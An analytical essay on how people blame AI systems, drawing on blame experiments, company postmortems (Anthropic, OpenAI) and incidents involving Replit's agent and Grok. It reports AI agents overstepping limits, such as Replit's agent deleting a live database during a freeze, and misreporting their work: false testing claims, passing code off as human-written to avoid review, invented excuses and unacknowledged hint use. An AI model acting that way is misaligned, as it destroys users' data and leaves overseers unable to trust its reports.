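Recklessness lies between accident and intention, and means knowing of a serious risk and acting anyway. In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), Kneer and Stuart asked 347 people about Jarvis, a robot that manages a company's potato fields. Jarvis calculates a 20% chance that a new fertiliser will pollute the groundwater but still applies it to the fields.

Some participants read about a simple version of Jarvis with no concept of pollution or human health. Others read about a version that had these concepts and could form hypotheses about what people think, and a third group read about one that also had something like emotions. Participants blamed the simple robot much less than the other two and were much less inclined to agree that it knew about the danger to people, but adding emotions made no further difference.

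Participants appeared to blame the company less as the robot became more capable, and Kneer and Stuart warn that blame may shift from people to machines. But the difference in blame for the company fell just short of significance (p = .055). Even if the effect is real, it would be reasonable. Participants were asked how much blame the company deserved for letting Jarvis manage the fields, and it is more careless to put a robot in charge of fertiliser if it has no idea of human health than if it has some.

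*Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) compared a robot with a human employee and a subcontracting company. Some of the 513 participants were told that the agent, Jarvis, knew the fertiliser would pollute the water. Participants ascribed similar knowledge to all three kinds of agent and judged their actions about equally wrong. They agreed that the robot knew as readily as they agreed that it "knew", in quotation marks, or that it merely had information.

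Stuart and Kneer take this as evidence that people mean it literally when they say a robot knows something. I don't think it shows that much, because participants had already read in the story that Jarvis knew and may have agreed only for that reason. Participants also accepted the quotation marks about as readily for the human employee, so they may not have read them as hedging.

The robot got less blame when people fell ill than when rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody fell ill. Stuart and Kneer suggest that real harm makes people look for a human to hold responsible. If so, companies would be less able to shift blame to a machine in the cases that matter most. However, participants rated only Jarvis, so the study can't show whether they would have blamed anyone else instead. In the experiment with the three versions of Jarvis, whether harm occurred had no significant effect on how much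 participants blamed the robot.

### Adding the developer to the story

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments about an AI that hacks into bank accounts. Participants rated each party on a separate scale from 0 to 100, so they could blame one party more without blaming another less.

When a user asked the AI only to "generate money quickly" and it chose to hack a bank, participants blamed the AI more than the user (74 to 50). When the user had ordered the hack, they blamed the user more (87 to 47). With the roles swapped, an AI asked a person to make money and the person decided to hack the bank. Blame for the person averaged 94, higher than the 74 for the AI that had made the same decision.

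The fourth experiment added the AI's developer, which had either ignored worrying safety test results or skipped the tests. Participants saw the developer as about as much of a cause as the user when the user ordered the hack, and about as much as the AI when the AI chose to hack. Compared with the earlier experiment, ratings of the user fell, while ratings of the AI barely changed. Carro and Lagnado argue that this counts against the "responsibility gap", the idea that nobody may be responsible for what a sufficiently autonomous system does.

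The result is encouraging for anyone who worries that companies will escape notice, but participants learned from the vignette exactly what the developer had done wrong, which users of a real product seldom know. The comparison is also between separate samples, and participants in the later one were nearly nine years older on average. The detailed statistics are hard to check because the results paragraph for this experiment repeats the one for the next experiment.

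The next experiment, unusually, divided the AI into two parts. A language model interpreted the user's request and planned the steps, and an "agentic tool" with access to the necessary resources carried them out. When the user had asked only for money, participants blamed the tool (79) more than the language model (70), although the model had directed it step by step. The user also received much less blame than in the earlier experiment, where participants had read about a single AI (28 compared with 50).

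This result may not carry over to a real coding agent, where the equivalent would be to blame the harness for running a command more than the model for writing it. The vignette described the tool as acting autonomously, which a harness that only executes commands does not do.

### Is the AI a scapegoat?

In 2020, Stanford's medical centre left nearly all of its more than 1,300 resident physicians out of its first round of COVID-19 vaccinations. Its leaders apologised and pointed to a "very complex" algorithm. Joo opens with this case as an example of how an organisation might use a machine as a scapegoat. The protesting doctors chanted "Algorithm sucks", but some also held signs that read "We don't trust them".

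The experiments show that many people will give an AI some of the blame, and that when jurors can no longer blame the AI, some shift its share to the user or the victim. They don't show that blaming an AI makes people think better of the company. Joo found that the company received a smaller share only when the shares had to total 100%. In the second mushroom experiment, people who blamed the AI more also blamed its developers more, with a correlation of 0.63. General harshness alone doesn't explain this correlation, because how much people blamed the AI was unrelated to how much they blamed themselves.

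That last result also counts against the idea that people blame an AI to protect themselves. Mara and colleagues had reason to expect such an effect. In their first experiment, half of the 410 participants saw explanations of the app's choices, which showed the parts of the photograph that had mattered most and similar examples. These participants blamed the AI a little less afterwards, 3.72 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.15. The explanations may have helped them notice the mistake, making it harder to blame only the app. But they did not blame themselves significantly more, and when the second experiment tested three kinds of explanation separately, none changed how much people blamed the AI.

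None of these experiments had a company publicly blame its AI and then measured whether people accepted that, so the fear that companies will deliberately hide behind their AI remains untested here. Making participants divide blame into shares that add up to 100% is still the right format for studying courts that divide damages, because those courts use percentages too. In those courts, even a small share assigned to the user or the victim can cost the victim money, whatever jurors privately think of the company.

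These vignettes rarely separate the model from the product layer, so it is often unclear what participants mean when they blame "the AI". In the story of the deleted records, the AI system wrongly assumed that old orders didn't matter, which sounds like the model's error. The researchers also told participants that the company could easily have built a feature that asks before deleting files, which is a product decision. A juror who assigns the AI 15% of the blame could be referring to the wrong assumption or the missing feature. If she means the feature, she has blamed the AI for the company's choice. A juror who blames only the missing feature has probably identified the right party to pay, but may have overlooked the model's own tendency to delete what it takes to be useless.

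## Cases in which the company disclosed the cause

Participants in the blame experiments judged invented stories, but users have also tried to explain what happened in real products. In four cases from 2025 and 2026, Anthropic or OpenAI disclosed at least part of the cause, so we can compare users' explanations with the company's.

### Claude's decline in August and September 2025

In early August 2025, some users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. By the end of the month a few faults were obvious, such as Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an English reply. Other users noticed only a general drop in quality, and many noticed nothing.

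Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a series of notices on the company's status page, denies that the company ever lowers quality on purpose because of demand. The full explanation, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, repeats the denial and extends it to time of day and server load. Neither records what users thought had happened, but companies rarely deny things that nobody has alleged, so some users had presumably accused Anthropic of rationing quality at busy times.

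Anthropic disclosed that the cause was three overlapping bugs in the systems that run the model. On 5 August, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for an upcoming version with a much longer context window. At first this misrouting affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

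About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted. A small share of requests can affect that many people because each person sends so many. If 0.8% of messages were misrouted at random, about a third of people who sent 50 messages would have at least one misrouted. The actual misrouting was not random, because Anthropic's routing is "sticky" and follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. One programmer could get poor answers all afternoon while a colleague using the same model had no trouble, and each would have had good reason to doubt the other.

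The stray characters came from a wrong setting that Anthropic introduced on 25 August on servers that use Google's TPU chips. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belong in the context.

The remaining bug was in the step that picks each token from the model's list of probabilities. Anthropic's servers split this work across several chips and used a shortcut to find the most probable tokens. In December 2024 the company found that the most probable token was sometimes dropped because different operations used different numerical precision, and it added a workaround. In August 2025 it rewrote the code, believed it had fixed the underlying problem, and removed the workaround. Removing it exposed a deeper fault, in which the shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results. The failures depended on irrelevant circumstances, such as which operations had run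 just before, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

With this bug, the servers could discard the right word even when the model had given it the highest probability. A user who concluded that Claude had become careless would have correctly noticed a bad answer but blamed the model for an error that occurred on the servers.

Comparing the chat app with the API, as Kirgis and Wang and their colleagues did, would not have isolated these bugs, because they affected the API too. Comparing suppliers would have worked better, because only the misrouting reached the versions of Claude sold through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% of requests on Google's.

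Anthropic published the full explanation on 17 September, 43 days after the misrouting began. An earlier notice, on 9 September, listed only two faults. Judging by the dates and models it gives, they were the misrouting and the token-picking bug. The notice didn't mention the change that caused the stray characters, although Anthropic had reversed it a week earlier.

Much of the delay came from Anthropic's own trouble working out what was wrong. Early complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback. The company's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

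### Claude Code in March and April 2026

In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code complained that it had become forgetful, repetitive and less intelligent, and that it chose tools oddly. Some also reached their usage limits sooner than they expected. Many suspected that Anthropic had secretly downgraded the model. They attributed the change to the company's intentions, whereas Grush had wondered whether Claude was sick of the questions.

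Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces the complaints to three changes in the product layer. The API was unaffected.

| Change | Began | Ended | Decision or accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | A decision, which a message in the product explained |
| Deletion of earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | A decision to delete once, which a bug turned into constant deletion |
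| Instruction to be brief | 16 April | 20 April | A decision with an effect Anthropic had not foreseen |

The explanation came 50 days after the first of these changes and a week after the last.

Reasoning effort is a setting that governs how long the model works on a problem before answering. Anthropic set it to high by default when it brought Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Code in February, and the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed to have frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort gave slightly lower intelligence but much shorter waits, so Anthropic made medium the default. Users could turn the effort back up, but most kept the default.

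The caching bug made an unchanged model seem forgetful. On programming tasks, Claude writes out its reasoning before it edits a file or runs a command. Claude Code sends this reasoning back with the rest of the conversation each time, and without it the model has no record of why it acted as it did. Processing all that text again takes a lot of computation, so Anthropic's servers keep a processed copy, called a cache, and discard it after a period without activity.

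On 26 March Anthropic tried to make it cheaper to return to an old session. Once a session had been idle for more than an hour, its cache was gone and the servers would have to process the conversation again anyway. Claude Code was supposed to delete the older reasoning once, when the user came back, and then let new reasoning build up as before. Because of a bug, for the rest of the session it instructed the API with every request to keep only the latest block of reasoning.

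Suppose a programmer comes back from lunch and asks Claude to rename a function throughout a project. Claude reasons that one file must keep the old name because another program depends on it, and renames the rest. A few messages later, Claude can still see its edits but no longer has that reasoning. The file it left alone now looks like an oversight, so it renames the function there too and breaks the other program. To the programmer, who remembers the whole session, Claude seems to be ignoring a decision it made ten minutes earlier. If the programmer sends a message while Claude is using a tool, Claude loses even the reasoning behind its current step.

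The deletions also meant that the cached copy no longer matched the conversation, so the servers had to process more text from scratch. Anthropic believes this is why people reached their usage limits early. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce, and engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. When Anthropic later gave the faulty code to Opus 4.7 along with the surrounding code, the model found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

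Anthropic describes Opus 4.7 as wordier than its predecessor, so a user who complained about its long answers was describing the model correctly. In response, the company added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless a task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. After users reported problems, engineers ran the counterfactual test described earlier, removing lines from the system prompt to see what each one did, and tested the models more broadly than before. On one test, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each did 3% worse with the new line.

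Anthropic had released this line on the same day as Opus 4.7, so anyone comparing opinions of Claude before and after that day could have blamed the new model for the instruction's effect. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) makes such comparisons for many model releases, using 668,063 Reddit posts. Its data end in December 2025, before this episode. The paper credits part of the warm reception of Claude 4 to Claude Code, but a before-and-after comparison cannot separate a model's effect from the effects of other changes released with it.

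Users who suspected a secret downgrade were partly right. Anthropic writes that it never intentionally degrades its models, and its account is consistent with this if "models" means the weights. But in one of the three changes, it knowingly accepted slightly lower intelligence in exchange for speed, and it did not keep that decision secret. Anthropic mentions no announcement of the other two changes, but the harm they caused was unintended.

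The programmer Simon Willison (2026) concluded that the complaints had a real basis and that the harness was at fault, not the models. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* summarises the causes as three bugs. Calling them all bugs is too kind to the company, since two of the three were decisions that turned out badly.

A deliberate change and a mistake can produce the same symptom on the same day. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company shortened the Standard and Light thinking times for GPT-5.2 on 10 January 2026 because it had observed that users preferred faster answers. In the same update, it shortened the Extended setting by mistake, which it corrected 25 days later. Users on Standard and Extended would both have found the model thinking less.

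### Hidden and visible limits in Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would weaken some answers on purpose. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5 with a 319-page system card, a document describing the model's safety tests and safeguards. Page 13 described limits on requests for help with frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models or designing chips for them.

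Anthropic has since rewritten that passage, but Willison (2026) quotes the original at length. According to the original, the limits "will not be visible to the user" and Fable 5 "will not fall back to a different model". Instead, the product would weaken Fable 5's own answers, which it could do by altering the prompt, adding numbers to the model's activations as it worked (steering vectors), or giving the model a small amount of extra training.

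Anthropic's launch announcement describes different safeguards, covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (attempts to train a rival model on Claude's answers). These safeguards openly pass a request to another model, Claude Opus 4.8.

| | Cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation | Frontier AI development, as first released |
|---|---|---|
| What the product did | Passed the request to Opus 4.8 | Weakened Fable 5's own answer |
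| What the user saw | A notice of the switch | No notice |
| Anthropic's estimate of how often | Under 5% of sessions | About 0.03% of traffic |

The two percentages describe different safeguards in different units, and the 5% is an average over all kinds of work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts at Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding tasks, set off a safeguard and continued on Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 84.3%. Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights but fewer safeguards, scored 88.0%, and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. The product layer therefore probably accounts for most of the gap between Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but a reader who saw only Fable 5's score would take it as a measure of the model.

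News reports often treated the hidden limits and the visible fallbacks as the same thing. Goldman (2026) distinguished them in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. But Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* said that Fable 5 quietly rerouted requests to a lesser model, and The Next Web (2026) said that requests on every restricted topic quietly went to Opus 4.8. A later Fortune article (2026) also said that AI researchers' requests defaulted to a less capable model. An AI researcher who relied on these three reports might have checked which model had answered, found that it was Fable 5, and wrongly concluded that nothing had interfered with her request.

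Anthropic limited these requests because it worried about speeding up other developers whose systems might be as risky as its own but less well protected. Its terms of service already forbade using Claude to build competing models, but it expected some developers to ignore them. It explained the secrecy in a later statement, which Willison (2026) reproduces. If a safeguard is visible, attackers can see from a notice which requests fail and keep rewording them until one succeeds. A visible safeguard therefore has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic could aim a hidden one more narrowly, release it sooner and expect very few false positives, meaning harmless requests caught by mistake.

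The reasoning is sound but incomplete, because secrecy also withholds the information from honest users. Goldman summarises the critics' view as a basic expectation that a tool will either do what someone asks or tell them that it won't. A researcher who gets a weak answer about training infrastructure can't tell whether the model is bad at the subject, her prompt was unclear, or Anthropic has interfered. At 0.03% of traffic, interference would usually be the wrong guess, but once she knows of the policy she can't rule it out. The hidden limits could therefore make people distrust many answers that Anthropic hadn't interfered with.

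Critics disagreed about how much was wrong. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, some worried about the effect on academic research. The open-model researcher Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, accepted that Anthropic was entitled to its visible filters but objected to the hidden limits. Jeremy Howard, of the research group Fast.ai, complained that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, an objection that would still apply if users were shown a notice.

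In *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, mkotlikov describes a model that will sabotage its own work "on purpose when it decides" that a prompt might compete with Anthropic. This wording credits the model with a decision Anthropic made when it designed the safeguard, though it may just be loose phrasing, since the post also criticises Anthropic by name. Calling the hidden limits "just a filter" would be equally misleading, because Fable 5 would still have written the weakened answer, with the company altering its input or its internal workings.

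Such alterations can also produce behaviour that looks like emotion. According to the system card, early prototypes of the hidden limits made the model's reasoning fail repeatedly, and copies of Mythos 5 running with them showed "apparent distress". Anthropic reports that the version it launched did not increase signs of distress. If a prototype had reached the public, users might have described the model as distressed without being able to know that the hidden limits had caused the behaviour.

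Anthropic soon reversed the policy. On 10 June, the day after the release, it told Fortune that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and on 11 June it revised the system card. Flagged requests about frontier AI development would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as biology requests did. Anthropic had disclosed the cause from the first day, since the original system card described the limits. But the launch announcement did not mention them, and nobody who received a weakened answer would have known it was weakened.

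### False positives and fallback notices

When Anthropic made the limits visible, it warned that users might see more false positives. But the most conspicuous ones came from the deliberately broad biology filter that Fable 5 had from the start. The software engineer Addy Osmani reports that the question "what's your favorite lobe-finned fish?" went to Opus, apparently because the filter treated a question about fish as biology.

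Osmani suspected that a government review had made the filter more sensitive. The US government had placed export controls on Fable 5 on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended access until 1 July, when it brought the model back with a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that this classifier flags more harmless requests, but its examples are routine coding and debugging, so Osmani's explanation fits an interrupted debugging session better than a question about a fish.

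The same announcement describes the "safety margin", a band of probably harmless requests that Anthropic's classifiers block on purpose. Anthropic itself says that users experience this margin "as a model refusing to respond", although a separate classifier makes the decision and Opus usually answers.

In early August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier, which reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its own testing. A user who found Fable 5 less restrictive about biology that month was probably noticing the effect of the retrained classifier.

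Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes the notices as they stood in autumn 2026. The app notifies the user that the model has switched and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. Users can change a setting so that a blocked request pauses the conversation instead of being answered by another model.

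These notices make it much harder to mistake Opus for Fable 5, but they can leave the reason for the switch unclear. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including saved memories, files and search results. If the nurse asks for help with her work schedule, an old note about snake venom could trigger a switch, and she might conclude that the classifier had misread her question. If she goes back to Fable 5 in the same conversation, the text that caused the block may still be there and cause another, which someone who didn't know this could mistake for Claude holding a grudge.

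### ChatGPT's safety routing in September 2025

OpenAI announced that it would reroute sensitive conversations before the routing began. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), dated 2 September, OpenAI wrote that it would soon send some of these conversations, such as those in which the system detected signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. Bellan (2025) reported in *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT* that OpenAI was facing a lawsuit over a teenager who had died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT.

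Around 27 September, users noticed that a model they had not chosen was answering some of their messages. Many of them cared a lot about which model they had. In August, OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, then restored GPT-4o after protests.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded within about a day, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. He said OpenAI was testing a safety router that might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics". The router worked message by message, and ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked. The Decoder pointed out that ChatGPT did not notify users of a switch, and that the description now covered far more than acute distress. Some users found the practice patronising.

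In this case some users correctly identified the responsible part of the product. *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, by a pseudonymous user, Lex (2025), examines the technical data attached to 48 exchanges, which included the name of the model that had answered. The model Lex had chosen answered a request to condense ChatGPT's last reply. When Lex began much the same request with "That's amazing, Nexus", using a pet name for the assistant, a model called gpt-5-chat-safety answered instead.

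This small counterfactual test supports the complaint that harmless warmth could trigger the router. But Lex gives only one example of each wording, and other differences between the two moments could have affected the routing. The claim that OpenAI was systematically policing users' attachment to ChatGPT needs much more evidence. OpenAI had also partly disclosed the router, announcing it on 2 September for a narrower purpose.

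Without that technical data, a user could easily have thought that GPT-4o itself had turned formal in the middle of a personal conversation.

*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) analysed 61,846 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, from August 2025 to March 2026. GPT-4o's defenders wrote about how OpenAI managed the model as well as how the model behaved. But people who join a campaign against a company's decision are likely to mention the company, so these posts are a poor guide to what ordinary users thought when a reply suddenly sounded different.

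On 3 October, OpenAI began sending many of these conversations to GPT-5 Instant, which it had trained to recognise distress and which now handled them as well as its reasoning model did. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October, confirms the rerouting to "safer models". It also estimates that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.05% show signs of suicidal thoughts, and 0.03% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It does not give the share of messages that the router redirected.

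These figures show why even a good detector could reroute many harmless messages. Sensitive messages make up at most 0.09% of the total, or 900 in a million. Suppose the router catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. It would redirect 810 sensitive messages and about 9,990 harmless ones. These two rates are hypothetical, but OpenAI also compares detecting such conversations to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The router could therefore have often caught harmless messages, as users believed, even if they were wrong to think OpenAI intended this.

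### Limits of company accounts

Companies publish such accounts about only some problems. Anthropic opened its 2025 investigation because complaints had become frequent and persistent. A company may never investigate a fault that affects few people, or that users take for the model's normal behaviour. Even a large fault can be invisible in measures of general opinion. Rahimzadeh and colleagues found that the share of negative Reddit posts about Anthropic fell from 49% in late 2023 to 27% in late 2025, a period that includes the three infrastructure bugs, though a two-year trend could hide a short rise in negative posts.

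All four cases involve the product layer, but that doesn't mean most complaints do. Companies often report the model's own misconduct elsewhere. The system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 states that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. In one example, Claude reported that it had tested its work end to end when it had not. In another, it tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. A user who had just read about the caching bug might dismiss behaviour like this as another fault in the harness.

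Users are sometimes right to blame the model, as when some called GPT-4o a flatterer after an update. OpenAI withdrew the update on 29 April 2025 because it had made the model's answers too agreeable.

The companies also judge themselves, and outsiders cannot check Anthropic's denial that it ever degrades quality on purpose or its counts of affected requests. OpenAI estimates that its October 2025 changes reduced undesirable answers on mental health topics by 65% to 80%, but it defined "undesirable" and measured the reduction itself. It consulted outside clinicians, who agreed with one another about individual answers 71% to 77% of the time. Admissions that embarrass the company, such as Anthropic's statement that its tests had missed problems its users noticed, are easier to believe.

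Even an honest account may not explain every complaint. Anthropic could not reproduce the token-picking bug on Sonnet 4 and reversed the change there as a precaution. In its report on Claude Code, it did not say how many complaints the three changes leave unexplained. The caching bug affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so any forgetfulness in a session without such a break had another cause.

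## What happens when users ask the assistant to explain itself

Companies explain only some of their failures, often weeks later, so a user who wants a reason today will probably ask the assistant. Suppose a classifier blocks the nurse's question about snake venom, and the app displays "I'm not comfortable with that," a sentence its developer wrote. She types, "Why not?" If the app saved that sentence as one of the assistant's turns, the model receives her question after what looks like its own refusal, with no mention of a classifier. The natural continuation is a reason, so the model writes one in the first person, perhaps that details about venom could help someone cause harm. To the nurse, this seems to be an explanation from whatever blocked her question, but the model didn't make that decision.

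### What the model has to go on

A model can explain an event using its training, the text in its context and perhaps, to some extent, its own internal activity. Much of what happens in the product layer leaves no trace in any of these.

| Question for the assistant | Where the answer is | Can the model report it? |
|---|---|---|
| Did someone tell you to avoid this subject? | System prompt | Yes, if the instruction is in its context |
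| Which command did you run? | Record of the session | Yes, while the record is still in its context |
| Did a filter block my last message? | The classifier's log | Only if the product passes the result on |
| Which model wrote the previous answer? | Routing data | Only if the product passes the name on |
| Why did the company change this? | The company's staff and documents | Only from public reports, through training or search |
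| Why did you choose that word? | The model's own computation | Sometimes, and only in part |

A "yes" in the table means only that the model could give a true answer. The company may have instructed it to keep the system prompt confidential, or the model may leave out something that influenced it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the right answer in a prompt. Models used the hints but usually didn't acknowledge them in their written reasoning. A line in a system prompt could likewise shape an answer without appearing in the explanation. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed that people, too, often give confident reasons for their choices that leave out what influenced them.

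### Apologies and confessions

Chat records show what can happen when users demand a reason. For the master's thesis *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, Erdal (2025) searched WildChat, the collection O'Brien and colleagues used, for conversations in which users kept returning to an obvious error. Erdal found 24 and analysed excerpts from six.

The title comes from a user who wanted the driver page for an Acer laptop and got one wrong link after another. When the user complained, ChatGPT apologised and added that the link may have changed "since I last checked". This chatbot had no web access, so it had never checked. The excuse made the error look like the result of a change to Acer's website, when the model had written a wrong address.

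In another conversation with broken links, the user asked, "Are these fake websites you made?" ChatGPT's reply began "You got me there!" and agreed that the links were fake. The user wrote "Dick move dude" and left. The links did appear to be fake, so part of the confession was true, but nothing else in the excerpt suggests a plan to deceive. The user had asked a leading question, and after ChatGPT's answer, its failed attempts to help looked like a trick.

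Erdal calls this "performative accountability". The model produces the apology or explanation that a complaint calls for, whether or not it has any information about the cause. In one conversation, ChatGPT apologised when the user wrote "that is incorrect", but when the same user later asked for a new paragraph without a detail that was wrong, it removed the detail without apologising. The apology seems to have depended more on the complaint than on the error.

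Models don't agree with every accusation, though. When asked whether it had hallucinated an asteroid's number, ChatGPT denied it and called the mistake "an error in the information provided", which doesn't explain the mistake. The thesis can't show how common such exchanges are, because one of its searches was specifically for repeated apologies. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and current assistants with web access probably give fewer broken links.

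### Replit's deleted database

A false explanation can do more damage when the agent giving it can also act on the user's data. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code on request. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database during a "code and action freeze", when it was supposed to change nothing. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

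Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that Lemkin asked the agent whether it had deleted the database without permission during the freeze. The agent confirmed that it had and called this "a catastrophic failure on my part". It also wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking", and when asked to rate the damage, it answered 95 out of 100.

These answers mix statements the agent could have checked against a record with statements it could not. It could have read which commands it ran from the session record, if that was still in its context, but no such record would show panic. SaaStr's account repeats the word in quotation marks and uses it to explain the deletion, which it says followed empty results from database queries. The empty results may well have been part of the cause, but "panic" is a description the agent gave when someone demanded a reason.

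The agent also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the data, so he could not restore it. Lemkin says in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) that he tried a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, and it worked. Replit's public documentation already said that a rollback covers database changes, according to The Stack. But SaaStr reports that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups and rollbacks.

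SaaStr's account makes it possible to separate the agent's conduct from what the product contributed.

| Event | What the agent did | What the product contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Ran destructive commands without permission | Used one database for both testing and live data, and gave the agent access to it |
| Broken freeze | Changed code despite repeated instructions | Had no setting that could enforce a freeze |
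| False claim about recovery | Stated as fact something it had no way of knowing | Did not give the agent the relevant documentation |

heise online's *Vibe coding service Replit deletes production database* also reports that the service used a single database. Lemkin's freeze existed only as text that the model read, and he repeated it in capital letters. A permission setting in the harness would have stopped the command whatever the model made of his instructions.

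Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that such a deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". The company began to separate development and production databases, worked on a mode that lets the agent plan without changing code, and gave the agent access to Replit's documentation. According to Replit's current documentation, a published app gets its own production database.

Those changes limit the damage an agent can do, but they don't make it more likely to follow instructions. Lemkin wrote that the agent broke another freeze seconds after he had posted about the problem. A missing safeguard therefore doesn't fully explain the incident, because the agent also repeatedly acted against clear instructions.

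Lemkin later told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent when it told him it had deleted the database. The software engineer Goedecke, in *Do not yell at the language model*, advises against pressing an agent for admissions and having it write an apology, as Lemkin did. A model continues the conversation it has been given, so Goedecke expects a transcript full of blunders to make further blunders more likely, though he reports no test of this. A simpler reason not to seek a confession is that the record of commands is better evidence of what the agent did.

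### Grok's suspension from X

Lemkin could check the agent's claim by pressing a button. Users of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, had nothing to check it against when X suspended Grok's account on 11 August 2025. The suspension lasted less than half an hour, according to users cited by Gizmodo (2025). When people asked Grok about it afterwards, its answers included the following:

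- xAI had removed some "inappropriate posts" and added safeguards against hate speech.
- Grok had stated that Israel and the United States were committing genocide in Gaza.
- It had quoted statistics on homicide rates by race (in French).
- The cause was probably "bugs or mass reports" (in Portuguese).
- There had been no suspension.

Gizmodo and NewsX collected these answers. Dawn's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025) reports another version, which Grok gave to a reporter from the news agency AFP. According to that version, a July update had loosened Grok's filters, and its blunter answers had then triggered hate speech flags. The answer also included the sentence "Musk and xAI are censoring me."

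Musk called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said that Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended". X gave no official explanation. Musk had an interest in playing the matter down and did not say what the error was, so the cause is still unknown. Some of Grok's answers could be compatible with each other, since a moderation system might have flagged posts about Gaza as hate speech. But the range of answers supports Musk's second claim, because answers based on a record of the event should have agreed in every language.

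Asking the same question in several new conversations is an easy way to test an explanation. Conflicting answers can expose a bad explanation, but matching answers don't confirm that it is right, because a model can repeat the same wrong guess every time.

The complaint about censorship shows that a chatbot's false or unfounded explanation of itself does not always protect the company. A user who believed it would have blamed xAI for suppressing opinions, with only the chatbot's guess as evidence. A chatbot can also use earlier guesses as sources for later answers. The Hill's *Grok account briefly suspended on X* (2025) quotes Grok's correct answer that the reason "remains unclear". The answer then cited Grok's own deleted posts to support the explanation about Gaza.

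### Published system prompts as a check

In February 2025, users could get a better explanation of Grok's behavior from its system prompt than from Grok itself. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Grok was refusing to use sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI let users read the system prompt, and several found an instruction to "ignore all sources" that made this accusation. Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed that an employee had added it without asking anyone, and xAI removed it. Anyone who had decided that Grok admired Musk could see that an employee had written the rule.

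A second case came on 14 May, when Grok spent several hours bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that Grok told the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci that someone had changed its system prompt, and produced what it presented as the new text. xAI's statement also blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt, so a user who dismissed Grok's explanation would have been wrong about the main point. Platformer had warned readers not to trust a chatbot on this, but a model can answer questions about its system prompt because the prompt is text in its context. xAI's statement does not confirm the wording Tufekci received.

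The AI expert David Caswell asked Grok who might have changed the prompt, and its answer named Musk as the "most likely" culprit. A system prompt doesn't normally identify who edited it, so Grok's answer was a guess that anyone who followed the news could have made. xAI did not name anyone.

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Outsiders could then compare an odd answer with the instructions without relying on what the chatbot wrote about them. This works only if the published prompts match what the product sends to the model, and the prompts contain no information about classifiers, routing or training.

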